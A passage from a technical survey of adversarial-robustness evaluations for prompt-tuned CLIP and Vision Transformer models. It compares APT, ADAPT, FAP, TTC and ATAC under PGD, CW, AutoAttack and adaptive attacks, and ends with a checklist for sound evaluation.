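Gradients are also misleading if the attacker computes them for a different model. *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers* (Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this on Vision Transformers that have no text encoder and classify images with a trained output layer and learned vectors among the image patches. Its method, also called ADAPT, is unrelated to the ADAPT that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2026.

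They combined prompt tuning with adversarial training and with TRADES, the method from which FAP takes its two-part loss. In both cases, the usual attack used the gradients of the network without its learned vectors. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. The versions with learned vectors in every layer also retrain the layer that converts image patches into vectors.

| Training method and position of the vectors | Clean | 10 steps, vectors ignored | 1 step, vectors ignored | 10 steps, vectors included |
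|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, input only | 93.2 | 87.6 | 78.9 | 1.2 |
| Adversarial training, every layer | 94.8 | 90.3 | 82.5 | 3.0 |
| TRADES, input only | 89.8 | 84.9 | 79.7 | 1.0 |
| TRADES, every layer | 92.6 | 89.7 | 85.9 | 3.2 |

Two of the warning signs appear here. A one-step attack did more damage than a ten-step attack, and an attack that only queried the model for its answers reduced the accuracy of the two versions with vectors in every layer to 5.1% and 11.7%. Eskandar and colleagues describe this as gradient obfuscation. But ordinary PGD broke all four versions once it included the learned vectors, so the complete model's gradients were usable.

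ADAPT (2024) includes the vectors when generating its training attacks. Its two versions scored 38.3% and 40.2% under ten-step PGD, but only 19.9% and 18.1% under AutoAttack, so including the vectors did not make the PGD score reliable. The AutoAttack results are also odd in one respect, because one comparison method scored higher under AutoAttack (15.3%) than under PGD (12.1%), although AutoAttack should be the stronger attack.

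### Attacking APT with the wrong prompt

An attacker who uses a stock prompt against APT makes the same mistake, though a less serious one. Li and colleagues attacked prompts trained on all the data at 4/255, using either the learned prompt or one of the six wordings from their earlier experiment.

| Prompt used by the attacker | Unified context: robustness | Class-specific context: robustness |
|---|---|---|
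| The learned prompt | 24.76 | 27.05 |
| [CLASS] | 35.78 | 42.43 |
| a photo of a [CLASS] | 35.30 | 42.09 |
| an image of a [CLASS] | 35.37 | 42.10 |
| this is a photo of a [CLASS] | 35.26 | 42.04 |
| Random letters | 37.92 | 44.17 |
| Random digits | 36.58 | 43.35 |

A study that attacks with any of the four natural wordings would overstate robustness by 10 to 11 points for the unified context and by about 15 points for the class-specific one. All four wordings give almost the same result, so trying several stock prompts would not reveal the error.

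The mistake also distorts comparisons. It doesn't raise the score of hand-written prompts, which is about 10.3%, because they are essentially the same as the stock prompt. But it would increase the unified context's lead over them from 14 points to 25, and the class-specific context's lead from 17 to 32. The gap between the two kinds of context would grow from 2.3 points to 6.8. Anyone who reuses attack code written for hand-written prompts could make this mistake without noticing.

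Li and colleagues find the same table more reassuring, because attacks made with other prompts do less damage than attacks made with the learned one. If the learned prompt merely produced misleading gradients, attacks made with other prompts should do more damage. This is good evidence against that explanation, but all seven attacks use the same image encoder, so they could all miss a problem in the encoder.

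The higher scores apply to one real situation, in which the attacker knows the encoder but has to guess the prompt, as AdvPT assumes. However, an attacker with some labelled images could train a substitute prompt, which might be closer to the defender's than any stock wording. Li and colleagues tested only untrained wordings, so it is unknown how well a secret prompt protects against such an attacker.

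### APT under stronger attacks

The standard APT test targets the learned prompt, which is the only thing APT adds to the model. The attacker therefore already knows the defence, and the remaining check is to try better search methods. Li and colleagues did this for the same prompts with AutoAttack, using only 5,000 ImageNet test images because the full test set would have required too much computation.

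| Attack at 4/255 | Hand-written prompts | APT, unified | APT, class-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 32.98 | 54.95 | 59.43 |
| TPGD | 23.34 | 39.40 | 42.80 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 10.34 | 24.76 | 27.05 |
| CW | 10.02 | 22.17 | 24.69 |
| AutoAttack | 8.55 | 19.69 | 22.47 |

All three scores are 17% to 20% lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. APT's lead over hand-written prompts falls from 14.4 points to 11.1 with the unified context and from 16.7 to 13.9 with the class-specific one. Most of the improvement therefore remains, but the AutoAttack score of 19.69% is a better estimate of the unified context's robustness than the 24.76% in the main results.

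The TPGD results add nothing to the case for APT, because TPGD is much weaker than PGD against all three kinds of prompt. TPGD tries to change the model's prediction without using the correct label. Testing more attacks is only useful if some are at least as strong as the one already used.

Li and colleagues did not check for most of the five warning signs. They report no single-step attack, random search or attack with an unlimited perturbation budget. Their results at 1/255 and 4/255 can't show the effect of a larger budget, because the two sets of experiments use different encoders. Still, APT gives little reason to suspect misleading gradients. It adds no rounding or randomness, and the gradient passes through the same image encoder as with hand-written prompts.

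### The 2026 ADAPT on new classes

Chen and colleagues ran CW and AutoAttack on the new classes of ten datasets, leaving out ImageNet. All the methods in the table use a TeCoA encoder, and the budget is 4/255.

| Method | Clean | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts | 38.08 | 14.90 | 14.59 | 13.18 |
| APT | 26.63 | 9.83 | 9.45 | 8.56 |
| ADAPT | 35.03 | 14.41 | 13.64 | 12.59 |
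| FAP | 36.36 | 14.98 | 13.32 | 12.19 |
| ADAPT, vectors in both encoders | 37.80 | 16.45 | 14.86 | 13.79 |

These averages are probably a tenth too low, because the clean and PGD columns contain the same averaging error as Chen and colleagues' results for other encoders. The error doesn't affect the ranking.

The stronger attacks leave APT, ADAPT and hand-written prompts in the same order as in the base-to-new test under PGD.

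Methods with learned vectors inside the image encoder lose more of their PGD score under AutoAttack than the others do. FAP loses 19% and ADAPT with vectors in both encoders loses 16%, compared with 12 to 13% for text-only methods and hand-written prompts. FAP matches hand-written prompts under PGD but is a point below them under AutoAttack, where it also falls behind text-only ADAPT. The lead of ADAPT with vectors in both encoders over hand-written prompts shrinks from 1.6 points to 0.6. Differences this small could easily come from the choice of training images. PGD may be slightly less effective when learned vectors change the image encoder's gradients, though Chen and colleagues did not investigate this.

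They also designed an attack for someone who has obtained ADAPT's decoy prompts. It selects three wrong classes that compete with the correct one and resemble what the decoys have learned, then tries to push the image towards each. Averaged over 11 datasets, the attack lowered ADAPT's robustness from 27.48% to 23.62% on base classes and from 15.65% to 13.66% on new classes.

The results do not establish that the decoys reveal a small weakness, because an attack that tries three wrong classes and uses the difference between scores, as this one does, is often stronger than ordinary PGD even without decoys. The 13% loss on new classes is about the same as under AutoAttack, which does not use the decoys. Chen and colleagues do not report results for choosing the three classes without the decoys, which would show how much the decoys help. ADAPT discards its decoys after training, so an attacker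 who knows the target prompt already knows the whole deployed model.

### Defences that act at test time

The attacker's knowledge of the defence matters far more when the model changes the image, its vector or the prompt before answering. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) introduced test-time counterattacks (TTC), which need no training. TTC adds random noise to an image, which moves the vector of an attacked image unusually little, so TTC can recognise the attack. It then perturbs the image again to move its vector as far as possible from where the attacker left it.

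With an ordinary ViT-B/32 CLIP, TTC averaged 39.17% robustness at 1/255 and 20.63% at 4/255 over 16 datasets. The attacker knew CLIP's weights but not that the user would alter the image. Switching from PGD to CW at 1/255 lowered the average only slightly, to 38.17%, but CW is a poor check because it didn't account for the defence either. Xing and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows about TTC could get around it and outline how, but they give no results for such an attack.

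Su and Balogh (2025) measured this in *ATAC* while testing their own defence. ATAC compares an image's vector with those of five flipped or rotated copies. If the differences all point in roughly the same direction, it treats the image as attacked and corrects the vector along that direction.

ATAC's first reported robustness was higher than its clean accuracy. At 4/255, it averaged 80.9% robustness and only 60.2% clean accuracy over 13 datasets. On Country211, where the model has to name the country where a photograph was taken, ATAC classified 65.6% of the attacked images correctly but only 16.5% of the clean ones. True robustness cannot exceed clean accuracy, so the attack must have been helping the defence.

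Su and Balogh traced this to the direction of the attack. PGD pushes an image's vector away from the correct class, so the direction of the push contains information about the label that ATAC can use. When they raised the budget to 127.5/255 on six datasets, average robustness increased from 81.4% to 88.7%. At that budget, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier can tell them apart. The undefended CLIP scored almost zero under the original attack, so an attack that defeats the undefended model may still be unsuitable for testing the defended one.

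They then attacked both defences with full knowledge of how they work, using two strategies for each. The table shows averages over six datasets at 4/255.

| Defence | Unaware attacker | Informed attacker, weaker strategy | Informed attacker, stronger strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 16.5 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| ATAC | 76.7 | 24.3 | 7.2 |

TTC and ATAC each lost more than nine tenths of their robustness. Every informed score for an individual dataset is a multiple of 1/240, so the tests probably used only 240 images per dataset. That makes the exact scores uncertain by a few points but could not explain drops this large. Attacking ATAC took about 0.65 seconds per image, more than four times as long as attacking TTC, but this is still a trivial amount of time for an attacker.

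### Which checks have the large 2026 gains passed?

TAME scored highly under AutoAttack, a strong search method, but the attacker computed the perturbation before TAME adjusted its prompts. The attacker was therefore unaware of the defense, unlike in the tests that revealed weaknesses in TTC and ATAC. The same applies to TAPT.

Liu and colleagues hold CLBP to a higher standard by assuming an attacker who knows every component and targets the complete system. This is the right assumption, and it makes CLBP's results more credible than a similar score from TAME would be.

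The main comparison on unfamiliar datasets uses only ten PGD steps, and CLBP's randomly altered copies of each image make each gradient noisy. To judge how far to trust CLBP's scores, a reader would need to know how many random draws the attacker averaged over at each step. The same comparison also repeats TTC's published scores, which came from an attacker who did not know about TTC, so the defences faced different attackers. This favours TTC and therefore doesn't explain CLBP's lead, but it means TTC's scores don't show how well TTC would withstand an attacker who knew about it.

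ADAPT (2026) has passed the most relevant checks, including CW, AutoAttack and an attacker with access to its decoys. Its gains are also much smaller than those of the test-time methods. Until TAPT and TAME are tested against an attacker who anticipates their adjustments, their scores are not comparable with those of ADAPT or APT.

### What a sound evaluation must state

- The perturbation budget in testing, and the budgets used to train the encoder and the prompt.
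- What the attacker knows, including the learned prompt and anything the model does at test time.
- The exact prompt used in the attack, which should be the learned one.
- The number and size of the attack steps, the loss, and the number of test images.
- The results under AutoAttack and, if the defence acts at test time, under an attack designed for it.
- The number of random draws behind each gradient, if the defence uses randomness.
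- Clean accuracy, and the undefended model's score under the same attack.
- Robustness at increasing budgets, up to one at which no model could succeed.
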